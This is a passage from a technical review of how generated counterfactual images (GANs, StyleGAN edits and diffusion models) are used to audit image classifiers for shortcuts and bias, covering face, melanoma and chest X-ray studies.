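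Lang and colleagues call these findings hypotheses. Editing the eyeliner in a picture directly tests whether it changes the classifier's prediction, provided the edit changes nothing else. Editing pictures cannot settle the separate causal question of how eyeliner relates to haemoglobin in patients. This data doesn't meet the usual requirements for a causal claim about patients. For example, the people being compared should be alike apart from the factor under study, but women who wear eyeliner differ from everyone else in many ways. A reasonable next step would be to check whether the effect persists when the data include only women.

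The method also relies on human judgement. Experts could not always tell what an attribute showed. Before the panel met, one expert in each field chose which attributes the panel would discuss, partly by whether the change looked physiologically plausible. This criterion makes sense for finding new signs of disease, but it can exclude shortcuts, which often have nothing to do with physiology. The 27 attributes that the panel didn't discuss may include some shortcuts.

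### Letting the user name the attributes

StylEx is expensive. In the medical study, each generator took eight days to train on four of Google's specialised AI chips, and StyleGAN works best on standardised images such as X-rays. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis*, avoided the retraining by having the user name the attributes first. Their system, ZOOM, uses an existing StyleGAN2 and CLIP, a model that converts both text and images into lists of numbers that can be compared. To find the control for glasses, ZOOM computes

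Δt = CLIP("a face with eyeglasses") − CLIP("a face")

and translates the difference into a direction in StyleSpace. It then adjusts how far to move along that direction, making the target model's prediction change as much as possible. Two further penalties discourage it from altering the overall structure of the image or the property that the target model is supposed to detect. The sensitivity score for an attribute is the average size of the resulting change in probability.

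Luo and colleagues tested ZOOM on shortcuts they had planted. They trained an age classifier on 10,000 photographs of young people with a fringe, 10,000 of older people without one, and only 100 of each of the other two combinations. ZOOM correctly gave the fringe the highest sensitivity score. They then repeated the test with AttGAN, a generator trained on labelled examples of 15 attributes. The fringe again scored highest, but the other attributes scored lower than they had with ZOOM. They think this is because AttGAN separates attributes better, which would mean that some of ZOOM's smaller scores come from unintended changes.

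ZOOM can also change several attributes at once. With five attributes to adjust, including blond hair and pale skin, it flipped 62% of an ordinary age classifier's decisions. Adding beards, smiling and lipstick raised the rate to 91%. As with the searches over rendered scenes, these rates measure how easily a search can fool the classifier, and they rise when the search has more options. Flip rates for two classifiers are therefore comparable only if both tests used the same attributes and search settings.

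Luo and colleagues then trained the age classifier on such images. The share of decisions that a long search failed to change rose from 9% to 96%, while accuracy on real photographs stayed about the same (86.1% before, 86.3% after). This is a large gain against this particular search, but the same procedure produced the training and test images, so the result is weak evidence that the classifier would also resist other shortcuts.

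The reliance on CLIP is a more serious weakness. CLIP translates the user's words into edits, and the team also used it to check that each edit changed mainly the intended attribute. If CLIP associates glasses with old age, an edit that adds glasses could also make the face look older, and the check could miss it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Which Style Makes Me Attractive?*, used more concrete checks. They used models that locate points on a face or outline its parts to search for controls that, say, move the edge of the face without changing the skin colour. This ties each edit to a measurable change, but it works only for attributes that such models can measure.

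### Generated faces against real photographs

An earlier experiment on faces shows how much the choice between real and generated images can matter. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial gender classifiers on portraits of members of parliament from Scandinavia and Africa, and found by far the highest error rates for women with dark skin. But the groups also differed in hair length. Almost none of the light-skinned women had short hair, so a classifier that uses short hair as a sign of a man would make fewer mistakes on them.

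In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) tried to separate the two. Human annotators rated 5,000 generated faces for attributes such as skin colour, hair length, age and gender, and the team used the ratings to find a direction for each attribute in StyleGAN2's 512-number code. At first, shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine. The team fixed this by adjusting each direction to be perpendicular to all the others. They then generated 1,000 sets of eight matching faces, one for each combination of light or dark skin, short or medium-length hair, and male or female appearance.

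The team did not assume that the edits had worked. Annotators rated the new faces too, and the experiment used their ratings, whatever the generator had been asked to produce. After removing fake-looking or ambiguous faces, as well as children and teenagers, 5,335 images remained. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the effect of each attribute while holding the other rated attributes constant:

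log-odds of an error = β₀ + β₁ × (dark skin) + β₂ × (short hair) + β₃ × (beard) + …

The researchers tested two of their own classifiers, which had both done worst on dark-skinned women in the parliament photographs. On the generated faces, skin colour had a negligible effect, but gender, hair length, age, facial hair and make-up all mattered. These results suggest adding short-haired women and long-haired men of every skin colour to the training data, whereas the results on the parliament photographs suggest adding more dark-skinned women.

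This doesn't overturn the finding about commercial systems, which the team chose not to test, or make the original error rates wrong. Even if hair is the cause, the classifier still fails more often on dark-skinned women. One method measures who is affected, and the other identifies which property of the picture is responsible.

The generator also had side effects that could have influenced the result. It often added a beard when it lengthened a man's hair, which may be why long hair did not seem to increase errors for men. It also often added earrings when it turned a dark-skinned man into a woman. Balakrishnan and colleagues noticed the earrings only after the annotators had finished, so the regression couldn't correct for them. Earrings would make those women easier to classify and could have hidden a real effect of skin colour, so calling that effect "negligible" may be too strong.

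*Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) later extended the approach from judging a single face to deciding whether two images show the same person. For this task, an edit must also preserve the person's apparent identity. Human annotators again verified the generated faces.

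## What did altered skin images show about melanoma classifiers?

Melanoma, the deadliest form of skin cancer, can look much like a harmless mole. *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) examined what five AI classifiers use to tell melanomas from their lookalikes. As in the StylEx study of eyes and chest X-rays, a generator altered images to change the prediction, and experts then identified what had changed. Unlike in that study, most of the classifiers had already been released, including two in publicly available phone apps.

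| Classifier | Origin | Intended images |
|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | Copy of a well-known 2017 academic model, trained on the same data | Dermoscopic images and ordinary photographs |
| ModelDerm 2018 | Academic model with a later version approved for use in Europe | Ordinary photographs |
| Scanoma | Phone app | Ordinary photographs |
| Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD) | Phone app | Ordinary photographs |
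| SIIM-ISIC | Smaller copy of the winner of a 2020 competition | Dermoscopic images |

The team needed the networks themselves because the generator learns from how a classifier's output responds to small pixel changes. They unpacked the apps' installation files and rebuilt the networks in their own software. On 1,000 test images, the rebuilt Scanoma's outputs correlated at 0.99 with the original's. The competition winner combined 90 networks, too many to audit, so the team trained a version with three. Developers of some other prominent systems declined to share their models.

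The team used only images of melanomas and their lookalikes, drawn from two collections. ISIC 2019 supplied 20,260 dermoscopic images, taken through a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of the skin. Most show light skin. Fitzpatrick17k supplied 889 ordinary photographs from online medical atlases, with more varied skin tones. The team also measured accuracy on a third set of 282 photographs, the only one known not to overlap with any classifier's training data, and none of the five classifiers did well on it.

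### A benign and a malignant version of every image

The generator was a GAN that used a method called Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration, which Singla and colleagues had published a few years earlier. It receives an image x and a target c, which is one of ten ranges for the classifier's output (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2, and so on), and returns an altered image G(x, c). The classifier stays fixed while the generator learns to minimise

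loss = L_GAN + L_f + 3 × L_rec.

L_GAN is the usual GAN penalty for images that the discriminator network rates as unrealistic. L_f penalises any gap between the classifier's output on the altered image and the target output. L_rec trains the generator on two checks from the first section, composition and reversibility. For composition, the target is the output range that the original image already falls in. For reversibility, the generator has to undo its own change.

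Singla and colleagues gave L_rec a weight of 100. DeGrave's team lowered the weight until people could see the changes, and settled on 3. Unlike StylEx, the method has no separate control for each attribute, so all the changes in a new image happen together.

The team also changed the discriminator. When the generator tried to make an image that the classifier would classify as malignant, the original discriminator compared it with real images that the classifier had classified as malignant. This pushed the generator to copy everything typical of those images, including features that the classifier ignored. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024), a doctoral dissertation, describes a test of this problem. The team put a red dot in the corner of every melanoma image used to train the generator, but trained the classifier without dots. The original method altered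 the dot anyway, which could have led an investigator to report a shortcut that didn't exist. The new discriminator compared generated images with real images of every kind, and the generator then left the dot unchanged.

DeGrave and his co-authors conclude that every attribute that differs between their counterfactuals matters to the classifier. The red dot test supports a weaker conclusion, because it removed only one source of irrelevant changes. A generator might still darken both a lesion and the skin around it, even if the classifier responds only to the lesion.

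For each image, the generator made one version with a target output of about 0.05 and another with a target of about 0.95. Scanoma, for example, gave one lesion a 0.82 probability of being malignant. It gave the "benign" version 0.08 and the "malignant" version 0.94. The dermatologists compared these two versions with each other and not with the original. To see why, suppose the generator makes some change g to every image it produces, such as smoothing the skin, and adds a change b to make an image look benign or m to make it look malignant. Treating the changes as simple sums,

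malignant version − original = m + g,

malignant version − benign version = (m + g) − (b + g) = m − b.

The generator smooths skin in both versions of an image, so comparing the malignant version with the original would make smooth skin look like a sign of cancer. Comparing the two versions with each other avoids this, but it removes only the artifacts that both versions share. Blurriness was among the ten most frequent differences for SSCD on dermoscopic images. The app may respond to blur, or its generator may have blurred one version more than the other.

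### What two dermatologists noticed

The team trained ten generators, one for each classifier on each collection. They discarded pairs that did not fall on opposite sides of the classifier's decision threshold and pairs that either of two dermatologists judged to have visible artifacts. They kept an image only if its pairs passed for all five classifiers, and used 92 ordinary photographs and 100 dermoscopic images, for a total of 960 pairs. Both dermatologists, who also co-wrote the study, examined the pairs independently, taking about 30 minutes for every 20.

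A program shuffled the pairs from all the classifiers and randomly placed the malignant version on the left or right. The dermatologists chose the image that looked more like a melanoma, then listed the differences. For the first 100 pairs, they used their own words. The team turned these descriptions into a menu for the remaining pairs, but the dermatologists could still add new terms.

Lesion darkness was the most frequent difference for every classifier in both kinds of image. Darker lesions almost always went with a malignant prediction, which is also how dermatologists read them. The exception was ModelDerm on dermoscopic images, which it had never seen in training. More colours in the lesion usually counted towards melanoma, as did an irregular pigment network for DeepDerm and both apps, and these patterns also matched medical practice.

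The classifiers' responses to the skin around the lesion varied more. Pinker skin was associated with benign predictions from DeepDerm and malignant ones from Scanoma. Brown spots made some classifiers more likely to predict melanoma and others less likely. Prominent skin texture made Scanoma and ModelDerm more likely to predict a benign lesion. Hair was usually associated with benign predictions in dermoscopic images but sometimes with malignant ones in ordinary photographs. In Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), Roxana Daneshjou, who co-authored the study, suggests that a training set might by chance contain many melanomas on hairy skin. That could explain the result in photographs, but the dermoscopic result would require training data in which hair appeared more often with benign lesions.

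Some of these background features may not be shortcuts. Brown spots can be a sign of sun damage, which raises the risk of melanoma, and hair and skin texture give clues about where on the body a lesion is. A pink tint is more likely to be a shortcut, because it often covered the whole image and probably came from the lighting or the camera's colour settings.

The pairs also helped to explain individual mistakes. Scanoma wrongly classified one lesion as malignant, but the lesion was dark with an irregular pigment network, and the dermatologists on the team would have biopsied it too. In another false alarm, the benign version had more prominent texture in the surrounding skin, a feature dermatologists would not normally use to rule out melanoma.

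### Changing the colour by formula

These findings depended on a generator and on two people's descriptions of its images. To check one of them independently, the team changed the colour of all 20,260 dermoscopic images by formula. They converted each image to a colour system called CIELUV, in which L* is lightness and u* and v* together specify the tint, and replaced

(L*, u*, v*) with (L*, u* + 20 cos θ, v* + 20 sin θ).

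Changing the angle θ moves the tint around the colour wheel, through pink, yellow, green and blue. The team chose the distance of 20 by eye so that the shift would be visible but still plausible. They then compared each classifier's predictions before and after the colour shift.

Making images pinker shifted DeepDerm's predictions toward benign and Scanoma's toward malignant, as the counterfactuals had suggested. Two other colour formulas gave similar patterns. This is good evidence that colour itself affects the predictions, because a formula cannot add hair or redraw the edge of a lesion. But the formulas tint both the lesion and the skin, so they can't show which of the two matters. The team had no comparable way to add an irregular pigment network or remove skin texture, so the findings about those attributes still rest on the generated images.

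The colour check also shows why the frequency with which dermatologists noted an attribute doesn't measure the size of its effect on a classifier. They noted a difference in pinkness most often for SIIM-ISIC, in 42% of its dermoscopic pairs, but DeepDerm had the largest average response to any colour shift, a fall of 0.17 in its output. The frequency depends partly on how many images an attribute is relevant to, how readily the generator changes it, and whether a person can see the change. If a classifier is very sensitive to an attribute, a tiny change may be enough to flip its decision, and the dermatologists may miss it. The dermatologists usually agreed on the direction of an attribute's effect but noted the same attribute at different rates.

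### Skin tone or lighting?

In ordinary photographs, the second most common difference was darker skin around the lesion, which was consistently associated with malignant predictions. The darkening was sometimes a shadow or rim around the lesion and sometimes covered all the skin. This difference appeared most often with SIIM-ISIC, whose training images showed only light skin.

The altered images cannot show that the classifier treats dark skin as a sign of cancer, because skin can also look dark in dim light. The brightness of skin in a photograph is roughly the amount of light falling on it multiplied by the share it reflects. Skin that reflects 60% of the light in a dim room can look as bright as skin that reflects 30% in a room twice as bright. The generator had no labels distinguishing dark skin from dim lighting, so it learned only that darker-looking skin raised the classifier's output.

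The team tried to separate the two by changing the brightness of the ordinary photographs with three formulas. Unlike the colour results, the brightness results varied considerably with the formula. Even consistent results might not have settled the question, because darkening a whole photograph imitates a weaker lamp or a shorter exposure at least as well as it imitates darker skin.

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues wrote in the preprint of the audit, *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, that their method had uncovered skin-tone bias without their looking for it. DeGrave's later dissertation says that the precise explanation remains unclear, which fits the evidence better. Whether the classifiers respond to skin tone or to lighting, they could harm patients with dark skin. Camera makers have often tuned exposure and colour for light skin,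 so a classifier that responds only to lighting could also make more mistakes on dark skin.

Later studies also had trouble measuring skin tone from images. *CAMEO* (2026) reports abandoning a standard formula for sorting skin images by tone from pixel colours, because shadows, hair or the lesion itself had darkened many of the images it labelled "dark". Rendering can avoid this problem. *Skin Color Measurement from Dermatoscopic Images* (2025) uses a renderer in which the tester sets the exact amount of melanin, the main skin pigment, and varies the lighting separately. It found that one common way of estimating skin colour, from small patches of the image, had large errors that depended on the light.

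In *Automated Disentangling Analysis of Skin Colour for Lesion Images*, Yang, Rezk and colleagues (2026) trained a network to compress the colour of a skin photograph into a short code with roughly independent entries. They then photographed skin under different lamps, camera settings and temperatures to see how each changed the code. This method could make a better generator for an audit, but they used it to diversify training images, and they did not work out how skin tone itself changes the code.

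*When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (2026) provides more direct evidence that models can pick up patterns linked to skin tone. It tests a model that recognises features such as redness. Among images of the same disease, the odds that human annotators had recorded redness differed about sixfold between dark and light skin, and the model's odds of predicting redness differed about fourfold. The model was never given the patient's skin type, so it must have used something in the image, possibly the skin colour itself.

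### A 2026 audit with known answers

DeGrave and his co-authors could not check their findings against a classifier whose reasoning they already knew. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) added such checks in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*. They trained a diffusion model with seven adjustable inputs, one for each feature on a dermatologists' checklist, including pigmentation, blood vessels and a blue-white veil. They raised one input from 0 to 1 and measured the classifier's response, rather than searching for a change that flips the prediction.

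More pigmentation raised the melanoma score of all 15 classifiers trained on one dataset and all six trained on another. The average rise in the first group was 3.12 on the logit scale, enough to take a predicted probability of 5% to about 54%. Changing only the overall colour also changed the scores, and darker images scored higher. These results agree with two of the 2023 findings, and they came from newly trained classifiers and a different kind of generator.

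The pigmentation input increased the blue-white veil even more than it increased pigmentation, according to a separate model's scores of the generated images. Rahman and colleagues estimated that the veil accounted for only 3 to 18% of the effect on the melanoma score, while overall colour contributed about as much as pigmentation. But the changes they measured explained at most 29% of the variation in the classifiers' responses, so this breakdown is tentative.

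To check whether their audit could identify what a classifier relies on, the team trained control classifiers to recognise a single feature each. The blue-white veil was so rare that the "high" and "low" training groups for its control differed more in blood vessels than in the veil, and the audit found that the classifier responded to blood vessels. That finding may well have been right, but the control failed under the rule the team had set in advance. They then built new controls from pairs of images that differed mainly in one feature, and the audit identified that feature in all 16.

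They also trained 18 classifiers on randomly shuffled diagnoses, which can't teach a model anything about melanoma. Eleven of them still responded more to pigmentation than to the other main features. The 2023 audit had no such comparison, so pigmentation may have led there partly because almost any image classifier responds to it. That probably isn't the full explanation, because the classifiers trained on real diagnoses responded about four times as strongly as those trained on shuffled ones. Rahman and colleagues did not vary hair or the texture of the surrounding skin, so their results neither support nor weaken the audit's findings about those features.

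## How can a diffusion model search for the change that flips a decision?

The 2026 melanoma audit varied features chosen in advance. A diffusion model can also start from the prediction and search for whatever change reverses it, as the GAN in the 2023 audit did. Unlike that GAN, a diffusion model doesn't need to be trained separately for each target model, because the target model guides it only during image generation.

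### Removing noise with a pull in two directions

Suppose a classifier labels a face "not blond", and a tester wants to know what would change that. The program first mixes the photograph x with random noise ε:

x_t = √ᾱ_t × x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) × ε.

The number ᾱ_t falls from about 1 to about 0 as the step t increases. The program stops adding noise partway, when it has covered the fine detail but not the layout. The diffusion model then estimates the noise in the picture, removes a little of it, and repeats this until the picture is clean.

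To steer the result, the program shifts the noise estimate at every step. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, give the standard formula for a pull towards a label y:

new estimate = ε_θ(x_t, t) − √(1 − ᾱ_t) × ∇ log p(y | x_t).

Here ε_θ is the diffusion model's noise estimate, and p(y | x_t) is the probability that the target model gives to "blond". For each pixel value, the gradient, ∇, shows how much the logarithm of that probability would change if that value alone rose slightly. The program subtracts the noise estimate from the picture, so subtracting the gradient from the estimate adds the gradient to the picture.

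A distance term pulls the picture back towards the original. The gradient then becomes

∇ [ s × log p(y | x_t) − λ × d(x_t, x) ],

where d measures the difference from the original photograph, and s and λ set the strength of the two pulls. If λ is too large, the decision never flips. If it is too small, the result may show a different person.

### The same gradient without a generator

A tester could skip the diffusion model and add the gradient directly to the photograph:

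x′ = x + η × sign(∇ log p(y | x)).

This raises or lowers every pixel value by the same tiny amount η, in whichever direction favours "blond". The usual result is an adversarial example, an image that looks unchanged to people but that the classifier labels differently.

Tiny changes to many pixels can together flip a classifier's decision. A colour image of 128 × 128 pixels contains 49,152 numbers. If a barely visible change to each one adds 0.0001 to the classifier's score on the logit scale, together they add about 4.9, enough to raise a probability from 1% to 58%. The new image meets the usual definition of a counterfactual because it flips the decision and stays very close to the original, but it is useless for finding shortcuts.

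A diffusion model helps because it has learned to remove noise, and these scattered pixel changes look much like noise. A change in hair colour is more likely to survive the denoising. But most classifiers were never trained on half-noisy pictures, so their gradients on such pictures are unreliable.

Early methods differed mainly in how they handled this. At every step, DiME (2022) finished denoising the picture, measured the classifier's gradient on the clean version, and then returned to the noisy one. This took around 1,800 steps per counterfactual, according to Oueslati and colleagues. DVCE (2022) needed only one pass, but relied on a second classifier, trained to resist adversarial examples, to steer the gradient. ACE (2023) sent the gradient through the denoising process itself, then restored the original pixels wherever little had changed. FastDiME (2024) replaced DiME's repeated denoising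 with a quick one-step estimate of the clean picture.

### Pictures that divide two classifiers

*DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) made the search more general. It uses Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, with a sampling method that adds no randomness after the start, so the finished picture depends only on the starting noise and the text codes the model receives at each step. The program works out how changing these inputs would affect the finished picture's score, and adjusts them accordingly. It therefore gives the classifier only clean pictures, and the score can be anything the tester can compute from the finished picture.

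One such score is the disagreement between two classifiers, f and g, about a label y:

p_f(y | picture) − p_g(y | picture).

The team used it to compare CLIP with ConvNeXt, a network trained on ImageNet. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with the text of each class name. They found that CLIP labelled waffles "waffle iron", stone bridges "steel arch bridge" and a spoon on a wooden table "wooden spoon". It also gave the label "space bar", meaning the keyboard key, to a picture of those words against a background of outer space. CLIP seems to have been matching parts of the class name instead of recognising the object.

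The team then searched a large collection of web images for similar real photographs, and CLIP made the same mistakes on them. CLIP also labelled 14% of ImageNet's validation photographs of viaducts as "steel arch bridge". These checks make the finding much stronger than generated pictures alone would.

Disagreement between two classifiers does not show which one is wrong. For an image of an empty wine glass, ConvNeXt chose "goblet" and a vision transformer chose "red wine". The team counted both as errors, though many people would accept "goblet".

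Augustin's team studied spurious features by editing real photographs to raise or lower the activity of a single neuron in a classifier's last layer. Earlier researchers had labeled one neuron as a spurious influence on the class "fiddler crab". Raising its activity added sand around the crab, and lowering it removed the sand. These edits barely altered the crab but greatly changed the classifier's confidence in "fiddler crab". Dry grass had a similar effect on "prairie chicken". In another test, the team used a combination of neurons linked to "great white shark" to change the surface of the water in photographs of a fireboat and an alligator. The classifier then predicted a shark, although neither picture contained anything resembling one.

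These edits could reveal the background's influence because the team had set the distance term to penalise changes to the main object. For its ordinary counterfactuals, DiG-IN instead outlines the object and penalises changes everywhere else, so these counterfactuals are unlikely to reveal even a strong background shortcut.

The ordinary counterfactuals also start with a change to the text prompt, such as replacing "dog" with "cat", so Stable Diffusion generates a rough cat before the classifier has any influence. In a user study, people rated 76.0% of DiG-IN's counterfactuals realistic, compared with 40.4% of DVCE's. They preferred DiG-IN's image in 59.5% of comparisons and DVCE's in 18.1%. But some of the realism may come from what Stable Diffusion learned about cats, which may differ from what the classifier uses.

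### Realistic pictures can still be adversarial

*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) argues that researchers had paid too much attention to realism and small changes. A classifier's output can have odd local dips and bumps even among realistic images, and a search for the smallest change tends to find them. The paper proposes three requirements instead, adapted from a 1993 list for explaining expert systems. A counterfactual should reflect what the model generally responds to (fidelity) and change only a few things (understandability). The tester also needs enough different counterfactuals to see all the features the model relies on (sufficiency).

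The paper's method, the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE), trains a copy of the target model whose output varies more smoothly, then follows the copy's gradient. After every step, it restores the original pixels in areas that have changed little. When it looks for a second counterfactual, it blocks the changes it made in the first.

To detect adversarial flips, the team trained another copy of the target model from a different random start and checked whether the edited image flipped that copy too. They also measured whether the counterfactuals could help repair the target model. A "teacher", a classifier trained without the shortcut, picks out edited images that flipped the prediction even though the correct label stayed the same. These images go into the training data with their original labels, and the target model trains again. The improvement is

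Gain = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before),

measured on test data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. An increase in accuracy from 80% to 90% is therefore a Gain of 50%.

One test used the smile classifier from the first section, with its planted copyright tag.

| Method | Flip rate | Flips shared by the retrained copy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% | 3.0% |
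| FastDiME | 57.5% | 14.8% | 8.3% |
| ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% | 37.8% |
| SCE | 94.0% | 100% | 69.6% |

DiME's high flip rate is misleading, because only about 11 of every 100 photographs produced a flip that also occurred in the copy. Most of the other flips were probably adversarial, even though DiME uses a diffusion model.

The team also removed parts of SCE one at a time, testing on simple images of a grey square where the planted shortcut was the background's brightness. Without the diffusion model, the share of flips that carried over to the copy fell from 96.1% to 41.4%. Without the smoother copy's gradient, the flip rate fell from 100% to 2%. SCE evidently needed both parts on this dataset, but these images are far simpler than photographs.

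### Hospital stains and blue eyes

The same group at the Technical University of Berlin also planted a shortcut in medical data. Camelyon17 contains microscope images of lymph-node tissue from several hospitals. The researchers trained a tumour classifier on images in which all the tumours came from one hospital and all the healthy tissue came from another. Because hospitals stain their slides differently, the classifier could get every training image right from the stain alone. Retraining on SCE's counterfactuals gave a Gain of 22.0%, while retraining on DiME's made the classifier slightly worse.

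*SCE-LITE-HQ* (Zeid and Bender, 2026) replaced SCE's specially trained diffusion model with existing ones, Stable Diffusion 3 for photographs and PathLDM for tissue slides. Its Gain on the tissue images was 47.9%. Zeid and Bender suggest that a generator trained on varied data helps, since one trained only on the biased images may learn the same bias.

Existing models also let the search run at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, where details such as eye colour are visible. In one example, the search changed a face's eye colour as well as its hair, which suggests that the hair classifier used blue eyes as a sign of blond hair. FastDiME, which worked at a lower resolution, didn't reveal this, but the two methods also differ in other ways.

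Smoothing also helped on the blond-hair task, where following the smoother copy of the classifier instead of the original raised the share of non-adversarial flips from 44.4% to 86.7%. However, the researchers judged whether a flip was adversarial with a classifier smoothed in much the same way as the one that guided the search, which gives their method an advantage over those that follow the original classifier's gradient.

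### Moving along one direction at a time

In January 2026, the Berlin group had already presented a method that does not follow gradients. Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, introduced DiDAE, which turns a photograph into a code z using an existing model such as CLIP. It then changes the code along a single direction v_k,

z′ = z + δ × v_k,

and a diffusion model draws a new picture from the result. The directions can come from labelled attributes, such as "blond" and "male", or from an algorithm that finds regular patterns in the codes.

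The January version chose δ to reverse the decision of a simplified copy of the target model. This sometimes pushed the code outside the range of real images. The October version, *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, moves each attribute to the most extreme value found in a set of real images. It made about 14 face counterfactuals per second, while SCE took roughly 50 seconds each.

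This speed makes it practical to search a large list of possible shortcuts. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* takes 6,144 directions from a public sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks CLIP's codes into many separate features, and ranks them by how often they flip a classifier. For the fireboat classifier with the planted water-jet shortcut, the jet came first. The simplified copy predicted 444 flips, the real classifier flipped on 109 of the finished pictures, and a check confirmed the intended change in 92 of those. A direction automatically labeled "hertfordshire" would have ranked second on predictions alone, with 309 flips, but only four were confirmed in the finished pictures.

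The method also found a shortcut that nobody had planted. A classifier trained to tell freight cars from passenger cars responded to railway tracks, and labelled empty tracks "freight car". The evidence for this shortcut is weaker than for the water jet, because the edits often redrew the whole scene instead of only adding tracks.

Its practical effect also seems small. Among test photographs with tracks, the classifier misclassified only one of 28 freight cars and one of 17 passenger cars. Retraining raised the average accuracy across four groups of photographs from 96.4% to 97.2%. Correcting a single photograph in the group of 28 would raise that average by about as much (0.9 points).

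### Do some methods score well with meaningless patterns?

The October paper also challenges how its authors had previously measured success, because classifiers trained on the same data can share weaknesses. A meaningless pattern that fools one may fool a retrained copy too. The paper applies this criticism to SCE, which produced shared flips for 96.5% of faces on the blond-hair task, compared with 58.9% for DiDAE. SCE often did so by painting masks and textures over the face.

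The pictures give this claim some support. The paper shows every method's results on 16 randomly chosen faces, so the examples weren't picked to be flattering. The 2025 paper had already described a case in which SCE reduced the smile score by drawing a black outline around the face without changing the smile, but presented it as evidence of SCE's diversity. However, the authors have not yet run a study in which other people judge the edits without knowing which method made them.

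The second piece of evidence is that SCE had a lower Gain than DiDAE on this task, 23.4% against 35.5%. The paper argues that meaningless patterns can't raise Gain because the classifier learns nothing from them. Even if that is right, a low Gain can have other causes. An older method, the diffusion autoencoder (DAE), had a Gain of only 5.0% although 95.4% of its flips carried over to the copy. On faces, the paper mainly criticizes DAE for mixing hair with gender, not for making meaningless changes. SCE also had the highest Gain on the grey squares (90.6%), so at least there its edits contained useful information.

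Gain is also not very stable. On the grey squares, DiME's gain was 0.0% in January and 69.1% in October. ACE's gain in October averaged 38.8% across four runs, with an equally large standard deviation. SCE's 23.4% gain on faces comes from a single run.

The claim is therefore plausible for some of SCE's pictures, but the evidence does not show how much of SCE's high score comes from meaningless patterns. A more direct test would copy the texture from one edited face onto many others. If the texture flipped the decision for most of them, whatever their hair looked like, it would be the kind of universal pattern the paper describes.

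### Hair, gender and make-up

The paper also claims that methods with only one direction of change per classifier alter hair colour, gender and make-up together. A simple geometric example shows why we might expect this. Suppose a classifier adds a score for blond hair, h, to a score for looking female, g, and predicts "blond" when the total is above zero. A dark-haired man has h = −1 and g = −1. Changing only his hair score requires a move of 2 to reach the boundary, where the total is zero. Raising both scores by 1 also reaches the boundary, but the straight-line distance is only √2, or about 1.4, so the shortest route changes both hair and gender.

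The measurements support the claim for hair and gender. When the team plotted DAE's edits by how blond and how male the faces looked, the edits moved diagonally, changing both traits together, and two attempts on the same face gave the same result. The plot doesn't measure make-up, so the only evidence for that part of the claim is illustrations. The team also used DAE to represent three newer methods, TIME, GCD and LeapFactual, which it did not test.

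DiDAE's edits mostly changed one attribute at a time, but the comparison gave it an advantage. Its list of directions for this test contained only "blond" and "male", and the model that judged the edits had been trained on the same labels.

Editing attributes separately also makes flips harder to get. If a classifier uses both hair and gender, changing a dark-haired man's hair to blond still leaves his gender as a cue against the flip, and the paper describes the outcome as close to a coin toss. A failed flip therefore doesn't show that the classifier ignores hair, so the change in probability is more informative here than the flip rate.

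Oueslati and colleagues offer some further evidence that an edit to gender can also change make-up, though they use a different kind of method and give only examples. Their system, C-VCE, builds a layer of named attributes into the diffusion model, so that a user can switch "smiling" or "male" on or off. When they switched "male" on for images of women, the system removed make-up but kept long hair, because the training photographs included men with long hair.

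They also tried to add beards to women, a combination that is very rare in the training photographs. A version of DVCE succeeded in 74.8% of attempts, often by pasting on unconvincing facial hair, while C-VCE succeeded in 1.3%. C-VCE's low rate is a serious weakness for finding shortcuts. If a classifier treats beards as a sign that someone is male, the most useful test images are women with beards, and C-VCE almost never produces them. Oueslati and colleagues count the low rate as a strength because the pictures stay plausible.

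## Do chest X-ray models detect the disease or the signs that accompany it?

Chest X-ray generators have difficulty separating diseases from their treatments, much as C-VCE had difficulty drawing women with beards. A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, happens when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. On an X-ray, a small pneumothorax is a faint dark area at the edge of the lung, while the drain appears as two thin, parallel white lines. If most patients with a drain have a collapsed lung, a classifier can score well by detecting the drain.

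A classifier that detects chest drains instead of collapsed lungs would be of little use in a hospital. It would miss new patients, who don't have a drain yet, and raise a false alarm when the treatment had worked but the drain was still in. But an ordinary test would barely reveal the problem. In CANDID-PTX, a collection of chest X-rays, only about 1% of the images show a drain without a collapsed lung. The test portion has 1,865 images and 16 such cases, so a classifier that got all 16 wrong would lose less than one percentage point of accuracy. In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) used a diffusion model to make hundreds more of these images.

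### Why a prompt removes the drain as well

The researchers trained the diffusion model on 487,680 chest X-rays, together with text from radiology reports or lists of findings. The simplest way to edit a collapsed lung out of an X-ray is to give the model the image and the prompt "No acute cardiopulmonary process", a common description of a normal chest. When the researchers tried this with the prompt-only method from *LANCE*, the edit removed both the collapse and the chest drain.

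The prompt describes the whole picture, and few X-rays that fit it contain a drain. The generator had therefore learned the same correlation the team wanted to test for. If a classifier then changed its answer to "healthy", nobody could tell whether it was responding to the lung or to the missing drain. In another X-ray, the method failed to remove the collapse and added parts of a face and arms. The team suspects the generator was making the picture more like its training images, which did not include CANDID-PTX.

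An older method, DiffEdit, limits the edit to one region, which the generator chooses by comparing the old and new prompts. The team compared DiffEdit's outlines of collapsed lungs with hand-drawn ones using the Dice score. This is twice the area that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas and expressed as a percentage, so a perfect match scores 100. DiffEdit's outlines scored 18.4 and often included the drain.

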